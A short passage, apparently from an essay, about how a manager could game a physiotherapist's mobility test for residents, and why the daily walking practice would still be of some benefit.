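The manager could still game this test by having everyone practise standing up and crossing a room each morning, then seating them for the rest of the day. But the practice would at least keep them able to walk, and the physiotherapist could also ask when they had last been outside.
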